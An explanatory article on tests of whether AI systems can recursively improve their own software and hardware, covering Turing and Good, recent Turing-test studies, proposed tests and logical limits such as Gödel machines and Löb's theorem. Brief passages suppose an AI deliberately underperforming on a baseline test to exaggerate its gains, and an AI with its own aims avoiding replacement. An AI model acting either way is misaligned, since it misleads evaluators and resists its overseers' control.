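# Superintelligence Tests: AI Systems That Redesign Their Own Software and Hardware

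## Turing's question, Good's argument and the terms used

A superintelligence test judges an artificial intelligence (AI) system by whether it can make itself more intelligent. In the software test, the system rewrites its own programs. In the hardware test, it redesigns the physical machinery it runs on. In the combined test, it does both, with each change building on the other. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every domain of interest, and a system could pass one of these tests and still fall well short of that. The tests attract attention because of an old argument that a machine able to improve itself might quickly become superintelligent through an intelligence explosion, a large AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

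The idea of machines that redesign themselves goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. In 1950, Turing, a British mathematician, proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence, and in the same paper he discussed machines that change their own programs. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, made the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965.

### The imitation game

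In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The version people now call the Turing Test drops the man and the woman, and a machine passes if a judge, conversing in text, cannot reliably tell it from a human.

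Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines, because a machine could do something that deserved to be called thinking but lose because it did so in a very unhuman way. He replied that nobody need worry about this objection if a machine does play well. On his view, then, a pass is more informative than a failure. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Later writers often treated the implied 30% error rate as a pass mark, though Turing offered it only as a prediction.

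It took more than fifty years to get good controlled evidence, which concerns large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which one was human. Random guessing would pick the machine 50% of the time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, at 23%. The peer-reviewed version, Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in May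 2026.

The high scores depended on a prompt, written instructions given to the model before the game, which told it to play an introverted young person familiar with internet slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 dropped to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Those figures would still satisfy Turing's forecast, which shows how lenient it was. The language models still often fooled judges who had more time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, in which GPT-5 scored 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

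Most interrogators made small talk and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He added that the models could appear human but perhaps could not work out for themselves how to do it.

A smaller experiment in Finland bears on that last doubt. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions, instead of writing a persona for it. They added only a rule about matching the length of the human's answers. They expected the judges to win, since models see far less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In 36 games the judges' final verdicts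 were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. With so few games, the judges could still be somewhat better than chance. Their reasoning may be more informative than their verdicts. Judgements based on style of language scored −0.35 on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), because judges took slang for a human trait and the model used plenty of it. Judgements based on known quirks of language models scored 0.29.

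Machines have been less convincing in speech. In the English trials of *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real speakers to be human 86.7% of the time and the best machine 37.8% of the time, though the systems tested, which included GPT-4o, were not the newest available. People also still disagree about what passing the test in text would prove. Rapaport (2026) reports in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people think language models have passed and therefore show signs of thinking, others accept that they have passed but deny that they think, and others deny that any model has passed. None of these positions bears directly on whether a machine could build a better machine.

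### Turing on machines that change themselves

Turing came to that topic while answering the objection that a machine can never be the subject of its own thought. He replied that a machine could help to write its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its structure. It could also observe the results of its own behaviour and change its programs to serve some purpose better. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams."

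He returned to the theme at the end of the paper for a practical reason. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate a program able to play the game would take about sixty people fifty years. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. The first child machine would probably be poor, so an experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can usually think of a change to fix it, instead of waiting for a random one.

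A human still does the judging and redesigning in that scheme. If the machine did both, the result would be very close to what later writers mean by recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system builds a better version of itself, which is in turn better at building the next. A program that tunes its own settings once, and is no better at tuning afterwards, has improved itself but not recursively.

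Turing also addressed the puzzle of how such a machine's rules can change if fixed rules describe everything it will do. He answered that the machine has rules at two levels. Learning changes the lower-level rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity", while the rules of the learning process do not change. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

Turing also came close to the later argument when he compared most human minds to a pile of nuclear fuel below critical size, in which a stray neutron causes a disturbance that dies away. An idea that enters such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few minds were "supercritical", so that one idea sets off a whole theory. He left open whether a machine could be supercritical, and admitted that the passage was meant to encourage belief more than to prove anything. The following year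 he went further. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes him as saying that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

### Good's argument

According to Muehlhauser, Good had a version of the explosion argument by 1959. He published the famous version in 1965 (some catalogues give 1966) in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper mostly about memory, meaning and assemblies of brain cells. The argument takes up only a few sentences. Good was in favour of building the machine, and his opening sentence said that human survival depended on building one early. The argument has the following steps, two of which the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out.

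1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. So that machine can design one better than itself.
5. The new machine stands in the same position towards its own successor, and so on down the line.
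6. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Step 4 has a gap that is easy to miss. The definition compares the machine with any one person, but large groups of people design computers over decades, building on one another's work. A machine that outdoes every individual engineer might still not outdo the whole profession. A stronger definition of the machine could close the gap, but a machine that met it would arrive later.

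A bigger gap lies between steps 5 and 6. Suppose, on some invented scale, that the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 and designs a successor that scores 110. The successor is a better designer, but the easy improvements are gone, so the machine it designs scores only 115. The next gain is 2.5 points, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine in this line designs a better one, as steps 1 to 5 require, but none reaches 120. An explosion follows only if each improvement makes the next one at least as easy, a premise Good left unstated. In Turing's terms, the pile has to be above critical size. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee this, and much of the later dispute, including the attempts to settle it with economists' growth models, is about whether it is true.

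Good wrote about machines designing machines. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar point about programs. He wrote in *Scientific American* in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. He found it hard to say how near that threshold was.

### Chalmers's restatement

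Academic philosophers mostly ignored the argument until Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it so that an opponent would have to say which part was wrong. He defined AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI+ will follow soon after (within decades), and that AI++ will follow soon after that (again within decades). These timescales are deliberately cautious.

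Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a decision to forbid the research or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not define the term as anything that might prevent superintelligence, because that would make the argument nearly empty. An inability to find further improvements is therefore not a defeater, and it would make the last premise false. That premise rests on Good's reasoning, so the doubt about halving gains applies directly to it.

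Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are programs that run on the new chips, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the next takes six months. The full series of doublings would take four years, after which speed would be infinite. Chalmers noted that physical law rules this out, but speed could still increase greatly before it reached a limit. Either explosion could happen without the other, since a faster machine is not necessarily more intelligent.

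The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems. Chalmers adopted this assumption as a simplification and measured intelligence purely by behaviour, which lets him leave aside whether the machines understand or feel anything. A superintelligence test needs the same assumption, because someone has to be able to judge whether the system is more intelligent after the change than before it.

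### What a present AI system consists of

Turing's machine had a store, a part that carried out instructions and a part that kept them in order. A modern language model runs on hardware he would recognise, but the phrase "its own program" has become ambiguous because several things now determine what the system does.

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that are set by training and determine its behaviour. The "405B" in the name of Meta's model stands for 405 billion of them. To write a sentence, the computer turns the text so far into numbers, passes these through a long series of calculations with the weights, and obtains a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No programmer chooses the weights one by one, and people can learn only a little about what the model will do by inspecting them. Turing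 expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

The training code is the ordinary program that produces the weights. It repeatedly feeds the network text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. In later rounds it typically rewards answers that people or automatic checks mark as good. This arrangement matches Turing's two levels of rules fairly exactly, since the training code stays fixed while the weights change.

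A scaffold is the ordinary program around the finished model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It may let the model search the web, run code it has written, or keep notes from one session to the next. The persona in the San Diego experiments was also part of the scaffold. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with the persona and 36% of the time without it, although the model's weights were the same and only the instructions differed. The persona presumably didn't make the model more intelligent, but the gap shows how much changing the scaffold alone can affect a test score.

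The software consists of the weights, training code and scaffold. The hardware consists of the chips that do the arithmetic, the memory beside them and the cables that join thousands of chips into one machine. Compute is the usual word for the amount of this hardware, or of calculation, available to train and run AI systems.

A system that rewrites its scaffold keeps the same weights and can benefit within seconds. Rewriting its training code leaves the running system unchanged. The gain goes to a successor, which requires compute to train and is closer to Turing's child machine than to a mind editing itself. Redesigned hardware takes longer still, because the chips have to be manufactured before they can be used.

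## The three tests and how they differ from the Turing Test

Good wrote that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and his word "machines" covered both programs and the hardware that runs them. The three tests come from separating the two in his argument. Their wording leaves much open, and they are not an established set of tests that a laboratory could administer.

To pass the software test, a system must become more intelligent by changing its programs or weights while running on the same hardware. To pass the hardware test, it must design new hardware and be more intelligent when running on it, though people may build the hardware. Renting more chips of the existing kind would not count, because that adds hardware without changing its design.

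The combined test also requires the software and hardware improvements to be linked. For example, better software might design a better chip, the chip might make it practical to train a larger network, and that network might design the next chip. A system that made one improvement of each kind, with no connection between them, would pass the software and hardware tests but not the combined one.

Separating software from hardware also helps to show where a gain came from. If a system rewrites its code and moves to ten times as many chips on the same day, evaluators can't tell from a higher score whether the rewrite helped.

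### Five conditions for a pass

Nobody can yet grade a system on whether it "made itself more intelligent". An examiner first has to decide which parts the system must change, how much people may help, what counts as more intelligent, whether the gain must be general, and whether the system must be able to improve itself again.

The loosest rule about which parts count accepts any edit to the scaffold, even a new line in the model's instructions. A strict rule accepts only changes to the weights or to the training code that produces them. A model that criticises its own answer and tries again doesn't meet even the loosest rule. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026), a trade-press article, points out that such a model is only iterating. It uses more computation on the same problem, and the underlying model is no more capable afterwards. Saved notes are harder to classify, because an agent that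 writes what it has learnt to a file and reads the file next time has changed its later behaviour without altering its program.

People can help by choosing the goal, supplying data, approving each change, restarting the system after a crash or teaching it. Turing expected his child machine to need a teacher, and Hall (2007), writing in the journal *Minds and Machines*, estimated that teaching would take a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the work of programming an adult mind directly. A rule that a machine taught for twenty years hasn't improved itself would also exclude almost every person. A ban on all help would also make the hardware test impossible to pass while people run the chip factories. A more sensible strict rule would forbid help with the design and allow help with the manufacture.

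The hardest condition to define is "more intelligent". The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that intelligence is a single linear quantity. If that is right, a system can get better at some things and worse at others, and there may be no fact about whether it is more intelligent overall. An examiner can avoid this problem by choosing a set of tasks in advance. But a system that has seen the tasks can tune itself to them, so a strict examiner would use new ones. The examiner would also hold the amount of computation constant, because the same program often does better with more time. In the hardware test, a chip that runs the same program twice as fast gives the same answers sooner, which raises the score only if the tasks have a time limit.

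A gain can also be narrow. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify assuming broad ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives an example from 2025, when leading language models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" although GPT-4.5 had just fooled most of its judges. Arguably, a narrow gain should still count if it is in programming or chip design. A system would use those skills to make its next improvement, so a gain in them may matter more for an intelligence explosion than a broad gain that includes history and law.

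Finally, a single gain might come from luck or one easy repair. An examiner who requires repeated gains has to decide how many rounds are enough and whether the gains may shrink, as they did in the imaginary line of machines that never reached 120. No finite number of rounds can prove the process would continue, but a long run of steady gains would be much better evidence than a single gain.

### One case under loose and strict settings

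Suppose a company runs a language model in a scaffold that lets it write and test programs. The engineers ask it to improve that scaffold over a weekend, give it 500 practice problems to test itself on, and restart it twice when it crashes. By Monday it has added a step that checks its code for common errors, and it solves 325 of the practice problems, up from 250. On 500 fresh problems, with equal computing time, the old version solves 245 and the new version 290. Its scores in mathematics and legal reasoning have not changed. The engineers give the new version another weekend to improve its scaffold, and its score on fresh problems rises from 290 to 293, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

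| Condition | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Parts changed | Any software, including the scaffold: pass | Weights or training code: fail |
| Human help | People may set the goal, supply problems and restart the system: pass | No help after the start: fail |
| More intelligent | Higher score on the practice problems: pass | Higher score on fresh problems with equal computing time: pass |
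| Generality | A gain in one field: pass | Gains in several unrelated fields: fail |
| Repetition | One gain: pass | A further clear gain by the new version: fail |

The software test has five conditions, each with a loose and a strict setting, which gives 32 versions. The company's system passes two of them: the version with every setting loose, and the version that is strict only about what counts as more intelligent. The company and a critic could therefore disagree about whether the system had improved itself, even if they agreed about every number. The improvement on fresh problems is real and probably worth money, but it is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, mainly because the second weekend produced almost no further improvement.

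### Whether a successor counts as "self"

On Monday the company still had the same network in a better scaffold, so it was natural to say the system had improved itself. Suppose instead that the system had written new training code, and the company had used it to train a new network and then switched off the old one. The company would have a better system, but nothing that existed before the weekend would have become more intelligent.

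Writers differ over whether this is self-improvement. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes a single machine that surpasses people at designing AI and could "improve its own intelligence faster and better than humans can". Read literally, that excludes the company's old network, which builds a more intelligent successor but does not become more intelligent itself. *Beyond Superintelligence* sets out six stages that lead from iteration to an intelligence that improves its own successors. On that scheme, building a successor is the most advanced kind of self-improvement.

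It can be unclear whether an AI system that helps build its successor has improved itself. The successor may start from the old weights and receive further training, or it may start from random numbers and share only some code and data with its predecessor. People may also do much of the work. If a thousand copies of a model and two hundred engineers produce the next model together, the laboratory has improved its product, and how much credit the model deserves is a separate question. If the same model wrote training code that improved a rival company's next system, few people would call that self-improvement, even though the model did the same work. Hardware complicates the question further, because a chip that one system designs can usually run its competitors too.

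The dispute hardly matters for Good's argument, because a series of unrelated machines could produce an intelligence explosion as readily as one machine that kept its identity. The distinction may matter more for predicting what a system would do. A system with its own aims might willingly edit its scaffold but have reason to avoid being replaced by a successor with different aims.

### Comparison with the Turing Test

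A human judge decides the result of a Turing Test. *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests* identifies this as controversial, along with the choice of humans as the standard, because the judge compares the players without any objective criterion. A test of self-improvement replaces the judge's impression with two measurements, one before the change and one after. People still have to choose the tasks, and unlike Turing's interrogator, they may fail to recognise an improvement once the system's answers go beyond what they can check. The natural remedy is to use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as the factors of a very large number.

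The examiners also need to know how the result came about. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (Edmonds and Gershenson, 2012) describes Turing's test as a macro-level, post-hoc test, meaning it concerns the outward behaviour of a finished machine, whatever mechanism produced it. Such a test cannot detect self-improvement, because two systems could show identical gains when one rewrote its own code and engineers rewrote the other's. Examiners could distinguish them only with a record of who changed what.

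Edmonds and Gershenson also argue that the Turing Test checks for human intelligence rather than general intelligence. More demanding versions, which the cognitive scientist Harnad arranged in a hierarchy, have the same limitation. T2 is the ordinary text-based test, and T3 adds everything a body can do in the world. T4 requires the same internal workings as a human, and T5 requires a machine that no observation could distinguish from a human. Each level requires a closer likeness to a person, so a machine gets no credit at any level for exceeding human abilities.

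Tests of self-improvement have no such ceiling, but they also require no minimum level of ability. A program that plays chess very badly can pass by rewriting itself to play slightly better. A pass therefore shows that a system has improved, but judging how close it is to superintelligence requires a separate measure of its ability.

Deception can help a machine pass the Turing Test. In one of Turing's sample conversations, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012) questions whether anyone needs computers that misspell words or add incorrectly to fool people. According to *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), designers must limit a machine's abilities to make it pass. Doing that well is difficult because the machine has to know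 which questions a person could answer in the time available and what answers a person would be likely to give. In a test of self-improvement, hiding an ability normally lowers the score, but a system that did badly on purpose in the first measurement would seem to have improved more than it had.

The results also differ in form. The San Diego researchers ran over a thousand games, but each model was the same in the last game as in the first, so the extra games only made the estimate more precise. In a repeated software test, each round tests a different system. The result is a series of gains, and whether they grow, hold steady or shrink matters more than the size of any one gain.

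### Whether passing one kind of test means passing the other

GPT-4.5 passed the Turing Test without doing anything that would count towards the other three tests. It held a conversation, its weights stayed fixed, and researchers wrote the persona that made it convincing. Conversely, a program could look for faster ways to search through large sets of possibilities and apply what it finds to its own search, so that each version finds better methods than the one before. This program would pass any version of the software test that doesn't require a general gain, but it would immediately fail the Turing Test if it could output only code.

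A Turing Test harder than the five minutes of small talk that GPT-4.5 faced might include the ability to improve AI. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* describes the test as "AI-complete", which means that an interrogator could ask the machine to solve any problem that people can solve. People can design AI systems, so a machine that survived unlimited questioning would apparently need to be able to design them too.

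The objection is flawed because the paper counts a problem as solvable if all humans together could solve it, whereas a machine taking the Turing Test has to resemble only one human. Most people asked to improve a neural network's training code would say they had no idea how. A machine could pass by giving the same reply, and one that produced a brilliant design on the spot would reveal that it wasn't human. Even a machine that could describe an improvement would need access to its own code and a lot of compute to make it.

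A similar objection applies to the imaginary search program. If the examiner requires gains in every field, and the gains continue for long enough, the system should eventually become good at conversation and even at imitating people. This is plausible, but a system could improve in every field for several rounds and still not converse like a person.

Passing a test can be good evidence for a claim without guaranteeing that the claim is true. Kaas (2023), in *Transcendence*, defends the Turing Test on these grounds, following the philosopher James Moor, who argued in 1976 that the test can provide evidence that a machine thinks. Similarly, passing the software test can be evidence that an explosion is possible, and stricter settings make that evidence stronger.

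### Other proposed successors

People have proposed many other replacements for the Turing Test. According to an article in Scientific American, its author and the AI researchers Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso first looked for a single successor but soon considered several, because no single test can measure intelligence, just as none can measure athletic ability. Some proposals concern practical success. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) wanted to measure "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between present systems and a speculative superintelligence. Others concern morality. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes examining how a superintelligence reasons about its treatment of other intelligences.

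The GROW-AI test combines growth with ethics. Tugui (2025), in *The Next Question After Turing's Question*, replaces "Can machines think?" with "Can machines grow up?" and lists six criteria:

- autonomous physical and intellectual growth
- understanding and controlling entropy and gravity
- efficient software algorithms
- sensory and affective logic
- self-evaluation
- advanced autonomous wisdom

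Each criterion has its own "game", a realistic scenario with four scored parts. In the growth game, the system climbs ten levels of difficulty by adjusting its own methods without direct human intervention. In the gravity game, it has to keep its balance and save energy despite worn parts and unreliable data. This game suits a robot much better than a chatbot, although Tugui intends the test for both.

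An expert marks each part from 1 to 3 and combines the marks using fixed weights. For growth, the weights are 0.25 for progress beyond the starting level, 0.30 for learning new skills without losing old ones, 0.25 for stable behaviour after a change of software or hardware, and 0.20 for choosing worthwhile goals. A system with marks of 3.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.0 would score 0.75 + 0.66 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 2.41, just above the pass mark of 2.4. Different experts repeat the evaluation at least ten times and take the average. The final index is the plain average of the six criteria.

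Several marking criteria concern ethical maturity, such as whether the system explains its compromises and avoids manipulating people's emotions. A failed safety check can cap a mark at 2.0 or cause the whole test to be rejected.

This scheme settles more of the five conditions than most proposals do, but the scoring has problems. With a plain average, a system that hardly grows can make up for it with efficient algorithms. Tugui also writes that any part with a mark below 2.0 is "eliminated from the evaluation". If that means the mark is left out of the average, a very poor result could raise the average. The main evidence is a journal the system keeps about its own decisions, so the examiners would need an independent way to check it. The weights come from expert judgement, and Tugui calls them provisional until there are data to recalibrate them.

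The Einstein Test measures scientific originality. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) base it on what they call creative and disruptive insights, ideas such as relativity or calculus that were new to human knowledge and greatly changed it. They exclude chance discoveries, such as penicillin, and those made by exhaustive search, which is how they describe the periodic table. To pass, a machine given only the knowledge available before such an insight must reach the same insight or a formally equivalent one.

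In the special relativity test, a committee of physicists, historians of science and AI specialists would assemble everything known before Einstein's 1905 publication. The committee would check the training procedure for hints, and the developers would then train their system on that material alone. The system would receive the puzzles that prompted Einstein's work, worded so that they don't imply an answer exists. It could request experimental results, which a separate team would supply if the experiments were possible at the time. The test would end when the system presents an answer as correct or reports that it can't find one.

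Benrimoh and colleagues think that even one success would be remarkable, and that a pass would strongly indicate the possibility of superintelligence. They accept that a failure would prove much less, because far less text existed in 1905 than now, and a system that needs enormous amounts of data to learn well might fail for that reason alone. They therefore suggest a later stage, in which systems that have passed would work on unsolved problems. The rules allow a system to retrain itself during the test but don't require it to, so a system with fixed weights could pass by rediscovering relativity. A system that doubled its own programming ability could still fail if it made no such discovery.

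SuperARC was inspired by ARC, a set of visual puzzles that the software engineer François Chollet introduced in 2019. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), a team led by Hector Zenil based SuperARC on compression and a specialised type of probability to avoid the human-focused assumptions of other tests. Compression is relevant because anyone who understands a pattern can describe it briefly. For example, "the squares of the whole numbers" describes the list 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, however long it continues, and also predicts the next entry. Algorithmic probability treats shorter programs as more likely explanations. Each additional binary digit halves a program's weight, so a program ten digits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as probable.

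No general method can find the shortest program for every pattern, so any practical score must rely on approximations. SuperARC measures a system as it stands, but an examiner could use it in a software test by applying it before and after the system rewrites its software. Scores would not be capped at human level. Skill at compression may not cover everything people mean by intelligence, and anyone who doubts that intelligence is a single quantity will also doubt that compression can measure it.

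The proposal closest to the software test is a continually self-improving AI, one that can improve itself better than its creators can. In the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) identifies three ways human creators still limit present systems. A model needs a great deal of material to absorb new knowledge from a small, specialised collection of texts. Its training depends on a finite stock of human writing. Its training methods are limited to algorithms that human researchers can discover and explore. Yang describes the dissertation as a small step towards removing these limits.

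This definition compares the system with its makers, whereas the plain software test compares it only with its earlier version. Suppose a system raises its own score by 2% in a month, and its engineers could have raised it by 5% in the same time. The system has improved itself, but it isn't yet better at the job than its engineers. If they left the company and less able ones took over, the system could meet the definition without changing. The comparison also becomes harder once the engineers use the system in their own work, because the examiner then has to estimate what they would have achieved without it.

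## Whether a program can know that its own rewrite is better

A program can easily change its own code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, mentions computer viruses that rewrite themselves to evade security software. The new code looks different but does the same job. Self-improvement is harder because something must evaluate whether the new version is better, and in a system that works alone, only the old version can do this. If it evaluates badly, it will accept bad changes, including changes to the evaluation code.

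A software tester objected on the blog Satisfice that a program powerful enough to threaten humanity would need an even more capable program to debug it, which would need another, and so on without end. The objection holds only if a checker must be cleverer than whatever it checks, which is often false. A short, simple program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, even if finding the proof took a brilliant mathematician many years.

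### A machine that waits for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design for a self-rewriting program, a system that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

1. It starts with an initial program that has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher runs alongside it.
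2. The designers give the proof searcher a set of axioms, which are statements it may assume. They describe the hardware, the initial program, the costs of actions and whatever the designers know about the environment.
3. The axioms also define a utility function, the quantity the machine should maximise. A typical choice is u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)], where r is the reward at each step, t is the present step, T is the last step of the machine's life and E means the expected value. Time spent searching for proofs counts as a cost.
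4. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove things about them. It can extend a proof only in a few permitted ways, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, so no invalid step can get in.
5. The search succeeds when a proof ends in the "target theorem", which states that running the candidate rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
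6. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 5 is demanding because leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. It finds a rewrite that would earn 12 points an hour but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 12,000 points. Without that rewrite, it would find a better one after 50 hours and earn 15 points an hour from then on, for a total of 500 + 14,250 = 14,750. The target theorem is therefore false for the first rewrite, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, so it never makes a rewrite whose small gain would block a larger one. This optimality is relative to the axioms and to what the machine can prove from them.

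Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better, so it must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, however large. Schmidhuber answers that people could not do much without a proof either. That seems wrong about most engineering, since programmers regularly adopt a faster program because it did well in trials.

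The practical difficulty is worse. Generating every possible proof in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tests short programs that write proofs, so it finds long but regular proofs much sooner. But a useful proof would still have to cover the hardware, the environment and everything the machine might do later. Three years after the first version, he acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that nobody had built a practical Gödel machine.

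### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

Unlimited computing power would still leave a logical obstacle, which comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let A be any statement in its language. The theorem is:

If S ⊢ (Prov(A) → A), then S ⊢ A.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and Prov(A) is the statement that S has a proof of A. The part in brackets expresses trust in S, namely that if S proves A, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only for statements that it can already prove outright, so the expression of trust adds nothing. For example, if S could prove the part in brackets for the false statement 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent.

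*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may take a certain action once it has established A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable in S, but it can't infer from this that A is true. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed. Weaver's examples mostly adapt earlier work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

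A designer can check a single proof with a little trouble, but its successor will prove many things that the designer never sees. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is good. To approve the successor in advance, the designer must prove that every action the successor ever proves good really is good. Löb's theorem blocks this general step when both use the same logic, so the designer may have no way to prove that the successor is reliable, even if it is.

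Some rewrites avoid the problem. A proof that a fast sorting routine returns the same lists as a slow one doesn't depend on trusting any future proofs. A designer can also prove general claims about a successor that uses a suitably weaker logic. But if every generation did this, each would use a weaker logic than the one before, even though the goal is to become more intelligent.

Weaver considers changing the rule for action instead. The machine could treat "A is provable" as permission for anything that A would permit. This rule lets it act on the assistant's report, but it leaves other gaps. For example, the machine might prove that S can prove a property for each number individually, yet be unable to prove that all numbers have it. It might also prove "either A is true or A is provable", which ought to permit the action, but the rule doesn't cover it.

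Weaver's own proposal adds the concept of assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The system may infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible without contradicting itself. Weaver also proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. A machine that treats assertibility as a sufficient reason to act could therefore rely on a successor with the same logic. The designers still have to decide that assertibility is sufficient, because the system cannot derive this from its axioms.

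*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem from proof to knowledge and belief. Standard models usually assume that agents know the consequences of what they know, know that they know it, and know whatever logic can prove. Several of these models become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two new logics that avoid this inconsistency. So the obstacle depends on particular assumptions about reasoning, although the new logics don't make the proofs shorter.

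### Deciding whether a program is intelligent

Rice's theorem, from 1953, appears to show that a self-improving system can't avoid trust altogether by examining each candidate program to see whether it is intelligent. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it and others don't, then no single method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

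No program can perfectly detect whether other programs are intelligent. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P first and then, if P finishes, behaves exactly like a program that everyone accepts as intelligent. If P never finishes, the new program never answers anything. A perfect detector of intelligence could therefore be used to determine whether P finishes, and Turing showed that no program can do this for every P.

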